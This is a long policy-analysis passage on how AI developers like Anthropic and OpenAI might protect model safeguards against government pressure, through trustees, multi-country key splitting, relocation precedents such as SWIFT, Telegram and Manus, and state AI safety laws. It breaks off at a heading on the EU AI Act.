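Anthropic's prospectus lists government action as a business risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, the company cites the president's order to federal agencies, the supply-chain-risk designation and the export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and warns that similar actions could follow. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also fears selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas.

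Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so trustees could accept losing those contracts fairly easily. They would have more reason to worry about losing private customers, many of whom were alarmed when the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

The Trust played no known part in either of the 2026 disputes. Published accounts centre on Dario Amodei and other executives, who refused the Pentagon's terms themselves. The trustees may have advised them privately, but would matter more if the executives wanted to give in.

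Suppose the government orders Anthropic to supply a model to one agency without the filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. Refusal is a crime, and the chief executive wants to comply. The trustees would first have to find out about the order. Anthropic might not have to notify them, because removing a filter for one customer might not count as an action that significantly alters the business. If Anthropic amended its scaling policy to permit the change, the board would have to consult the Trust but could ignore its advice.

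If the order were classified, the company might not be allowed to tell the trustees anything about it. Officials could brief some of them. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, and Fontaine is a national security specialist. But a trustee who accepted a classified briefing would also have to keep it secret. Trustees with long careers around government may be better at negotiating with officials, but they may also find national security arguments more persuasive.

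Trustees who knew about the order would have several options.

- Replace directors. The Trust could remove the directors it elects and choose others who would contest the order. This could take time, since the trustees would have to find people willing to join a board that might soon face prosecution.
- Back litigation. The trustees could insist on directors who would spend money on a court challenge and ask for the order's suspension in the meantime. That protects the safeguard only if the court grants the suspension.
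- Resign publicly. If Bernanke resigned over a safety commitment, newspapers would certainly notice. But a gag might prevent him from explaining himself, and his departure would leave one fewer opponent on the Trust.
- Support withdrawing the product. The board could decide to stop offering the model altogether, and trustees without shares might accept the loss more easily than investors. An order under the Defense Production Act might forbid the withdrawal.

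None of these steps makes a lawful order unlawful, so new directors would face the same order and the same choice as the old ones. The trustees also cannot protect the company's officers from fines or imprisonment. If the trustees appointed a board that told employees to defy the law, they would be asking other people to accept punishment, and might be punished themselves.

Under the earlier inequality, a company refuses an order when D + H, its losses from complying, exceeds R, its losses from refusing. Trustees care less than investors about the lost revenue in R, and they may care more about the harm in H that a dangerous release would do. They can therefore lead the company to refuse an order it would otherwise obey when the government threatens only to withdraw business. This is easier at a public benefit corporation, whose directors have more freedom to put the mission ahead of profit.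 But when R consists mainly of criminal penalties, trustees have little advantage over anyone else.

### Taking over the controlling shares

A government could also bypass the trustees by taking their power. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take control by forcing shareholders to sell it all the shares for $200 million or 51% of them for $102 million. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes but does not otherwise limit what it can take.

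Two Anthropic shares carry most of the control over the company, and neither has any claim on its profits. The Class T share would let the government choose a majority of the board, and the Class F share would let it choose the remaining directors and win general shareholder votes. Porcaro thinks a court would still put some value on control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to sell its shares. The full price is roughly a fifth of annual federal spending, so a discount could make a real difference.

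Ordinary shareholders would probably sue. Porcaro suspects their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic has already warned them that the Trust may act against their financial interests. But courts might be sceptical of such a novel seizure, and a president might need approval from Congress. Porcaro doubts a seizure will happen soon.

Seizure would also weaken the free-speech objection to an order to retrain a model, because the company's own directors would give the instruction. Engineers could still resign, and the government would need enough of them to stay.

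Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone not committed to its mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Objectors could cite those provisions in court. But the purpose is broad, and directors chosen by a government could sincerely argue that arming that government with the best available model benefits humanity.

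It is unclear how directly Anthropic has warned investors about this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks, while Porcaro suggests that the prospectus may omit the risk of a cheap takeover through the controlling shares. Either way, giving control to a few trusted people protects a company from investors but also means a government could take control by seizing less.

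### OpenAI's Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI also separates control from ownership. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company's stock and can appoint every member of its board, as Porcaro notes. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made several commitments.

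Those undertakings require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

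The committee has a more useful power than Anthropic's trustees for holding back a dangerous model, because it can stop a release without first replacing the board. Its independence is harder to judge, because in October 2025 the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members, including Altman, so the Foundation was largely supervising its own board members.

The undertakings have an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's Trust appears to lack. If a federal official threatened to cancel a contract unless OpenAI dropped a safeguard, OpenAI could reply that it had made legal promises to two states, and the official could not release it from them. An attorney general might ask whether the directors had considered only the mission or had wanted to keep the contract. This is a modest example of Elster's point that one part of government can constrain another.

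A valid order under a federal statute would be different, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The attorneys general could argue in court that the order was invalid or narrower than officials claimed, but they could not authorise OpenAI to disobey it. They are also elected politicians with limited staff, and may decide not to fight the federal government over one safeguard.

### Trustees answerable to a government

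Governments themselves use similar devices when they distrust a company's owners. If a foreign group owns an American business that does classified work, the Defense Department can require a proxy agreement. The foreign owner hands most of its voting rights to a few proxy holders, who must have the department's approval, US citizenship, security clearances and no other connection to the owner. They oversee the business largely without the owner's involvement, although the owner keeps the profits and a say over a few major decisions, such as selling or closing the company. The Italian group Leonardo has held its American defence business, Leonardo DRS, under such an agreement.

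Proxy holders show that trustees can keep an owner out of a company's decisions for years. They succeed partly because the state supports them. If an owner ignored the agreement, the business could lose its clearance and its classified contracts. Anthropic's trustees would have no such support in a dispute with the state, because the government that enforces company law would also be making the demand.

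A Dutch case shows how fast a state can change who controls a company. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, makes basic computer chips in the Netherlands and elsewhere. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods and restricted changes to the company's assets, management and operations. He feared that its technology and production would leave Europe.

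The next day some of Nexperia's executives, with the government's support, asked a specialist business court in Amsterdam to intervene. Within a week the court had suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and appointed an independent director with a deciding vote. It had also placed nearly all of the shares under a custodian, and Wingtech lost control of the company while keeping its economic interest.

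The court had evidence of mismanagement, including concerns that Zhang had a conflict of interest over orders placed with another of his companies, so it was not simply carrying out the minister's wishes. Still, the effect was close to the takeover Porcaro imagines, and the state did not have to buy the company. A safety-minded developer could expect a government to look for similar allegations, and perhaps for executives willing to make them.

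Control of the shares did not give the Dutch side control of everything Nexperia owned. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, which handle much of its packaging and testing, and carmakers around the world warned of shortages. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary told its employees to take instructions locally. In November the minister suspended his order, though the court's measures remained. A government that took over an AI developer would meet less such resistance if the staff, computers and model weights were all within its jurisdiction.

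### Trustees in another country

A developer could try to strengthen a trustee body by appointing some members who live abroad. For example, an American company's charter could forbid it to release any model above a capability threshold without the promised safeguards unless three trustees in Canada, Switzerland and Japan agreed. A US official could not easily arrest these trustees or threaten their jobs, and the company could truthfully say that it had no authority to approve such a release alone.

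This arrangement should work fairly well against pressure, because an official who wanted an exception would have to persuade people in three countries, who would have little to gain by helping. It would not cover every demand. A veto over new releases would not block an order to delete a contract clause for a model already in use, and the trustees would need a separate veto over transfers of weights.

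The design is much weaker against a legal order. The trustees could refuse, but engineers in California could still turn off the safeguards. A valid federal order would override a rule in the company's charter. The Defense Production Act covers only orders that a company can fill, so the company might argue that it could not fill this one without the trustees' consent. A judge would probably not find this persuasive, because the company had created the restriction itself and could ignore it at any time.

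Secrecy makes the problem worse. If the order were classified, the company might commit a crime by asking foreign trustees for their consent. It would have to either obey the order without asking them or defy it.

A developer could also lose its defence work by giving foreign trustees a veto. Under the rules behind proxy agreements, the government considers whether a foreign interest could influence a company in ways that endanger classified information or contracts. Three people abroad with a veto over releases would at least raise that question, and the Pentagon already disliked the idea of calling Anthropic's executives for permission. The developer might have to move its government business into a separate subsidiary run by cleared Americans, and the foreign trustees could not protect anything there.

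The trustees' own governments could also pressure them. A Swiss trustee might resist the US government but feel obliged to cooperate with the Swiss government, so the company would have replaced one government's influence with that of several. And the trustees' veto would physically prevent a release only if the engineers needed something the trustees held, such as part of a cryptographic key.

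## Spreading a company across several countries

Jurisdictional diversification means placing staff, assets, keys or legal control in several countries so that no single government can reach all of them. A developer could, for example, keep part of a key or some of its staff and computers abroad. This is attractive because it might leave the company unable to carry out an order, which a canary or a promise to publish never does. But companies have usually moved whatever was easiest to move, and governments have then gone after what was left.

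### What a company can move

- Headquarters. Moving the parent company abroad changes which courts supervise its directors and which government can give it orders as a domestic firm. On its own the move is mostly paperwork, since the same people can go on working in the same buildings.
- Staff. An engineer in London can refuse to carry out an American order without much fear of arrest, at least until her next trip to the United States. The company can still give the job to somebody in California. The essayist jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points out that many researchers at American labs depend on visas, which officials could use to steer them towards more cooperative companies.
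- Data centres. The host government can inspect, seize or switch off the machines. The largest sites take years to build, so a developer in a dispute cannot move them.
- Model weights. A developer can copy them abroad quickly, but this takes nothing away from the home government unless the developer also deletes the copy at home.
- Decryption keys. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, and a key is short enough to divide among several custodians.
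- Legal control. Whoever can appoint the directors and instruct the staff can usually call back everything else on this list.

### Control counts for more than location

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to data in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

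If an employee in Seattle can fetch a file from Dublin by typing a command, the company controls that file. An American parent company usually also controls the data its foreign subsidiaries hold, because it appoints their managers. US courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to obtain the data or only the practical ability to do so.

The Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

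An American developer would gain very little by storing its model weights in Switzerland if it could still retrieve them at will. The CLOUD Act covers customers' communications and records, not a developer's own weights, but courts apply much the same test of control when they order a company to produce its own documents. An order under the Defense Production Act would be addressed to the company, wherever its servers were.

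Export controls can also prevent the move. American rules can restrict sending controlled technology abroad and passing it on from one foreign country to another. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. But the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 showed that the government could still restrict a particular company's model by letter. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A developer that waits for a dispute before sending weights or keys abroad may find that it needs a licence from the government it is trying to guard against.

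Under US regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption does not generally count as an export, if the sender avoids storing it in certain countries. Knowingly handing over a key that unlocks controlled technology requires the same permission as handing over the technology. A developer might therefore send encrypted weights to Zurich with fairly little legal risk but still need a licence to give someone there the key. It is less clear whether the developer would need a licence to hand over one share of a key, which unlocks nothing alone.

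### SWIFT moved its data and Washington negotiated

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury demanded large quantities of these messages to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT kept copies of its European traffic at a centre in Virginia, so the Treasury could use American subpoenas to obtain them. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in 2006, and European regulators then concluded that SWIFT had broken privacy law.

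SWIFT responded by opening a centre in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, storing messages between European banks only in Europe. The Treasury could then no longer get those messages by serving a subpoena in Virginia.

The United States and the European Union (EU) quickly negotiated an interim agreement to restore access, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010. A second agreement took effect that August. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request was necessary and as narrow as possible. It also limited searches to cases with a link to terrorism, excluded some purely European payments, and let an EU-appointed overseer question and block searches.

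The move interrupted American access for about seven months and replaced a subpoena with a treaty. That was a gain, although the treaty's conditions were weaker in practice than on paper. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the written requests had been too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them all.

Moving data worked unusually well for SWIFT because its headquarters and legal control were already in Europe. The data was so easy to subpoena only because copies were kept in Virginia. An American AI developer, by contrast, would start with its directors, most of its engineers and its controlling shares in the United States.

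SWIFT also had the European Parliament's support, but this did not protect it from every kind of pressure. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran and warned that SWIFT could face penalties if it kept serving certain Iranian banks. The EU opposed the sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The location of its servers made no difference, because a global payment network needs the American banks.

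### Telegram divided its keys, and France arrested its founder

Telegram, a messaging service run from Dubai, advertised a design much closer to what an AI developer might want. Ordinary Telegram chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company stores them in a form it could read. Telegram said it kept this data in several countries under different legal entities, split the decryption keys into parts, and never stored them with the data, so a government would need court orders from several jurisdictions. Telegram also said it had disclosed "0 bytes" of user data to governments.

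Outsiders could not verify Telegram's arrangement, and it had an obvious gap. Telegram shows users their old chats whenever they log in from a new phone, so some part of its system must be able to bring the data and the keys together many times a day. Whoever runs that system could presumably do the same for a government.

French police arrested Telegram's founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, without having to test any of this. They detained him in August 2024 when his private jet landed near Paris. Judges placed him under formal investigation for offences that included complicity in crimes committed on the platform and refusing to give investigators information. They released him on bail of €5 million and barred him from leaving France.

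In September 2024 Telegram changed its privacy policy. It had previously said it might disclose a user's phone number and internet address if a court confirmed that the person was a terrorism suspect. The new policy also covered people suspected of other crimes that broke Telegram's rules. Durov said that little had really changed and that Telegram had been answering valid requests in many countries since 2018, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier boast. By Telegram's own count, it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 by the end of the year, which suggests a large change in practice.

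French investigators wanted phone numbers, addresses and general cooperation, and the split keys may never have covered such records. No public evidence shows that Telegram reassembled the keys to hand over stored chats. Even so, a government that can detain the person who sets a company's policy can get the policy changed, and executives of AI companies travel often.

### Manus moved to Singapore and Beijing undid its sale

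Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking travel or screening job applicants. It builds on other companies' large models rather than training its own. It had made no safety commitment that China wanted it to break, so its case matters here only as a test of whether a company can escape its home government's control by moving abroad.

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in May 2025. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices and laid off dozens of people. It then moved to Singapore without seeking Chinese approval, according to people familiar with the matter, and its parent company reincorporated there. In December Meta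 announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

Manus had moved its headquarters, operations and place of incorporation, which is more than most companies would attempt. But China's commerce ministry opened an investigation within days of the sale. In March 2026 regulators summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and the authorities later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. By then Manus staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices.

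The Indian Express's *Why China blocked Meta's $2-bn deal for Manus AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing still regarded Manus's parent as a Chinese company. It also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times, which argued that where the business was now located mattered less than its links with China through technology, people and data. Manus had done its early research in China, and on this view moving later did not remove that link. Beijing reportedly wanted Meta to give up any data and technology it had already received.

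When the order came, Reuters said it was unclear how China could enforce it against a company in Singapore, but Meta complied. From early June, Meta barred Manus employees from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026), and it became independent again on 1 September. Weeks later, it was hiring a team to make products for the Chinese market (Global Times, *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*).

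China probably succeeded because two founders were within its borders and because Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, had reason to avoid a fight. Singapore did not try to stop China. According to a Caixin headline, Singapore's position was that the affair had broken no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns. A company that moves abroad for protection needs a host country that is willing to oppose its former one, and small trading states are often unwilling to do so.

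A more thorough move might have gone better. Ben Chester Cheong, a law lecturer quoted by Reuters, thinks Chinese companies can still relocate if they actually move their management, research, data and intellectual property, and obtain any approvals they need. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* suggests that founders who want to avoid Beijing's oversight will have to start their companies abroad. Neither course helps an established American developer much, because it has already done its research in the United States, and asking for approval gives the government a chance to refuse.

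### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft has tried to reassure foreign customers without moving its headquarters. In April 2025, as European governments worried about their dependence on American technology, it published its European Digital Commitments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the main one, a promise to go to court if any government ordered Microsoft to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe". Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost in court. It set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres.

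In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal officer at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without the French government's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

His answer is consistent with Microsoft's commitments. Microsoft promised to fight an order to cut Europe off, but it did not promise to defy an order to disclose data, and it could hardly have done so under the CLOUD Act. The European board doesn't change this while the American parent company keeps control of the systems.

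Microsoft's promise to fight a suspension has some value, because a lawsuit can at least delay an order and breaking a contract with a government would be expensive. But the promise is untested. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the court, which did not fully explain what had happened to the prosecutor's account. Sanctions on a single customer are more likely than an order to cut off services to a whole continent, and Microsoft's promise doesn't clearly cover them.

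If a government forbade Microsoft to serve Europe, its partners might use the Swiss backup to keep the software running for a while, though they would need engineers, hardware and security updates. An AI developer could similarly leave a copy of its model's weights with a Swiss partner, so that a ban like the Fable 5 directive would not cut off European customers. This would protect access to the model but weaken the developer's power to withhold it. The partner could run the model without the filters the developer had promised, and the Swiss government could demand the copy.

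### A key divided among three countries

Dividing an encryption key works best for a model that a developer has decided not to release. The developer could encrypt the stored weights, delete every other copy, and give shares of the key to custodians in the United States, Switzerland and Japan. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979.

A toy version shows how it works. Suppose the key is 7 and the numbers wrap round at 11, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates three shares:

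- United States: 7 + 5 × 1 = 12, which wraps round to 1
- Switzerland: 7 + 5 × 2 = 17, which wraps round to 6
- Japan: 7 + 5 × 3 = 22, which wraps round to 0

Any two custodians can recover the key. The American and Swiss shares differ by 5, so the random number was 5. Then 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps round to 7, the key. One custodian on his own learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with his share for some random number. Real keys are far too long to guess. The developer can also use a version that requires all three shares.

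If any two of the three shares can decrypt the weights, the US government cannot decrypt them by seizing the American share alone, but it needs only one foreign custodian to comply. Requiring all three shares gives every host country a veto, but then a single fire, lost password or hostile official could make the weights permanently unrecoverable.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. In this example, the American custodian always obeys the US government, and each foreign custodian has a 30% chance of giving way. Each custodian also has a 2% chance of losing its share in a given year, and all of these events are independent.

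| Arrangement | Chance that the US government gets the key | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole key held in the United States | 100% | 2% |
| Any two of three shares, one in the United States | 51% | 0.1% |
| All three shares needed, one in the United States | 9% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three shares, all abroad | 22% | 0.1% |

With two shares needed and one already held in the United States, the government fails only if both foreign custodians refuse, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Placing all three shares abroad cuts the government's chance of success by more than half without making accidental loss more likely, so a developer worried mainly about its own government should probably not keep a share at home. The real odds would be worse in one respect, because close allies tend to make the same decision. If Washington persuaded Tokyo, it might well persuade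 Bern too.

#### Custodians who can say no to the company

The arrangement fails if the custodians must hand over their shares whenever the company tells them to, because a court can order the company to give that instruction. The custodians need the right to refuse, at least when the company is acting under compulsion.

American courts have seen a similar scheme with money. Denyse and Michael Anderson, whom the Federal Trade Commission accused of running a fraudulent investment business, had put their money in a Cook Islands trust. Its terms removed the Andersons as trustees if a court tried to force them to bring the money back. In 1998 a federal judge ordered them to do so, the foreign trustee refused, and the judge jailed the couple for contempt. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision the following year. It doubted that they had really lost control of the money, and it was reluctant to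 excuse people who had arranged their own inability to obey.

The foreign trustee's refusal kept the money out of the court's reach, at least for a time, but the Andersons were jailed. Executives of an AI developer could likewise be jailed in the United States while the weights stayed safe in Zurich. A judge might be more sympathetic to a safety measure that the company had adopted years earlier for good reasons than to a scheme for hiding money, but few executives would want to rely on that.

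#### Weights in use

Neither way of dividing the key protects a model while it is serving customers. The chips have to work with decrypted weights, so anyone who controls the machines may be able to copy the weights. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and release it only to approved software, which makes copying harder for a data centre's staff. But the developer decides which software to approve, and a government could order it to approve something else. Officials could also order the developer to give them an unfiltered connection to the running model, in which case they wouldn't need the weights.

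In principle, a developer could run the first half of a model's layers in one country and the second half in another, so that neither site held all the weights. Every word of an answer would need at least one round trip between the two, which would take perhaps a tenth of a second across the Atlantic. The service would be slow, but each host country could stop it without being able to copy the whole model from its own site. The company's engineers would still have access to both halves. No large developer is known to work this way, and customers who pay for speed would dislike the delay.

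### Offers to Anthropic

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic gave other governments a chance to attract the company. In March 2026 the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, invited it to expand in the city. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, wrote to the chancellor and the president of the European Commission proposing a new base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, with money from European pension funds. He admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he wanted to provoke a bigger discussion. The head of a German AI industry association called it a "very, very nice idea" but doubted that Anthropic could leave behind its American investors, cloud suppliers and capital markets.

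British officials drew up more modest proposals, ranging from a larger London office to a listing on the London stock exchange alongside an American one, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. In April Anthropic, which had about 200 employees in Britain, announced a London office with room for up to 800 people, but it did not move its headquarters.

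The expansion did not give Britain much influence in Washington. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the June directive cut off foreign users, the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Austria's state secretary for digitalisation then urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, but Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions* notes that he did not explain how.

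Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* gives the most detailed case against moving a whole company abroad. Anthropic was about to receive around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one American project, whereas Europe's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips between them. The chips differ in power, but not by enough to close that gap. If Anthropic became a foreign company, the US government could use export controls to restrict its access to American data centres. Leaving would also have disrupted its plans to sell shares. Leicht thinks publicly inviting Anthropic to move may even do harm, because the US government knows it cannot leave and the company would have to prove its loyalty by refusing loudly.

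Anthropic's later deals fit this pattern. In August it agreed to pay the London company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing capacity. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computers are in West Virginia, so the deal does not place that capacity outside the United States.

#### More hosts, more governments that can compel

Leicht would prefer a gradual shift, in which American developers place a sizeable minority of their computing and business in allied democracies. He thinks this would let the host countries enforce their contracts. If a developer stopped supplying a host with its latest model, the host could shut down the developer's local data centre.

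That may be good for the host, but it gives the developer a second government to worry about. A state that can shut down a data centre to obtain a model can also do so to obtain one without safeguards. Britain has already served its secret notice on Apple, and EU rules due to apply from August 2026 let investigators in one member state demand user data from providers wherever they store it. Two governments can also fight over one company, as China and the Netherlands did over Nexperia. Leicht replies that any host can switch off the machines in its territory, so a developer is safer with several hosts than with all its machines under a government that has already threatened it.

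Spreading a company across several countries helps protect it against orders to stop. If a developer has independent operations in three countries, one government can close only the operation in its own territory, unless it also controls the parent company. But a government that orders the developer to hand over weights needs only one complete copy. If each of three host governments independently has a 5% chance of seizing a full copy in its territory, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single copy in one country.

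For a developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model, keeping extra copies abroad is therefore a mistake, even in a friendly country. Storing shares of a key abroad is different, because a government must collect several of them before it can use the key. Foreign offices fall somewhere between the two. Engineers in London could refuse to help retrain a model for the Pentagon, but their refusal would stop the work only if the company couldn't do it without them in San Francisco.

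## Safety minimums written into law

A legislated safety floor is a minimum safety duty, set by statute, that a company cannot waive by contract or policy. It gives the developer a legal reason to refuse a government order, whereas dividing a key among custodians or moving engineers abroad can put something the government wants out of its reach.

Suppose an official asks a developer to switch off its biology filter for one government laboratory. If only company policy requires the filter, the board can amend the policy the same day and agree. If a statute requires it, agreeing would be illegal, so the official would have to persuade legislators to change the statute, find a stronger law that overrides it, or talk the company into breaking it. These are all usually harder than persuading a chief executive. But the main AI safety laws in America and Europe rarely require any particular safeguard,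 so they would do little to help a developer refuse such a request.

### Who can remove a floor

A floor protects a developer from a government only if that government cannot easily take the floor away.

| Source of the floor | Who can remove it | What a US president can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| A US state | The state's legislature or Congress | Challenge it in court, or use a federal statute that overrides it |
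| Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses | Interpret it narrowly or decline to enforce it |
| A foreign legislature | That legislature | Put pressure on the country, or order the company to comply anyway |
| The US Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Argue in court for a narrow reading |

The US Constitution is the hardest of these to change, but it restrains governments and does not require a developer to keep any safeguard. It might give Anthropic a free-speech argument against an order to retrain Claude, for example, but it would not stop Anthropic from retraining Claude willingly.

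Some constitutions contain rules that nobody can lawfully remove. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because killing innocent passengers would violate their human dignity. The German constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity. No country appears to have a comparable rule about AI models.

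### What California, New York and Illinois require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and secures model weights. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell a state agency about serious safety incidents within 15 days. It may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

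SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, which is the closest it comes to setting a minimum. If a developer promises a biology filter in its framework and then switches the filter off, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The promise is legally binding only while it stays in the framework. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law does not forbid the release of any model, however dangerous.

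The developer can still change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, a looser deadline than Anthropic sets itself. The penalty is also small compared with the value of a large defence contract.

California also made allowances for the federal government. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's framework need not address the risk that a federal agency will lawfully use a model to cause catastrophic harm. Under section 5(d), the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body.

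The clause's effect depends largely on the word "strictly". If a contract only allows the Pentagon to use a model for any lawful purpose, the developer can probably keep its biology filter and comply with both the contract and SB 53. If the contract requires the developer to deliver the model without the filter, it cannot comply with both, and the contract overrides SB 53. No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet. On this reading, a developer and a federal agency can agree to terms that override SB 53, so the law doesn't really set a minimum for federal contracts. The government might even argue that an order a company had to accept under the Defense Production Act counts as a contract.

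#### New York's lost prohibition

New York nearly banned dangerous releases of AI models. The original version of the state's RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

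The amendment, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has no such prohibition. Its requirements closely resemble California's, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

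New York still forbids large developers to deploy a model until they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement doesn't limit which models a developer can release after filing.

#### Illinois's auditors

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the findings.

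The audits could help expose a government override. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must describe any significant departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. But it may redact the published copy to protect national security, and an override that began just after one audit might not be reported for a year.

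Illinois also protects whistleblowers. The version of its bill that one chamber approved before final passage set the same maximum penalties as New York's. Both states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Neither appears to have copied California's clause on federal contracts.

In all three states, a developer would not have to report a government taking a model's weights under a valid order. The transfer would be authorised, and the definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access that leads to death or injury. However, all three laws forbid developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company that had quietly switched off a filter would risk breaking these laws if it kept telling the public that the filter was in place. That gives it a modest legal argument against publishing a false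 warrant canary, at least until a federal court rules otherwise.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while states adopted modest laws that mirror what the industry already does. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators may well prefer laws that companies will accept. But if a law only requires a developer to do what it has already chosen to promise, the developer can weaken the requirement by changing the promise, to the extent that it has the right to do so.

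### The EU AI Act

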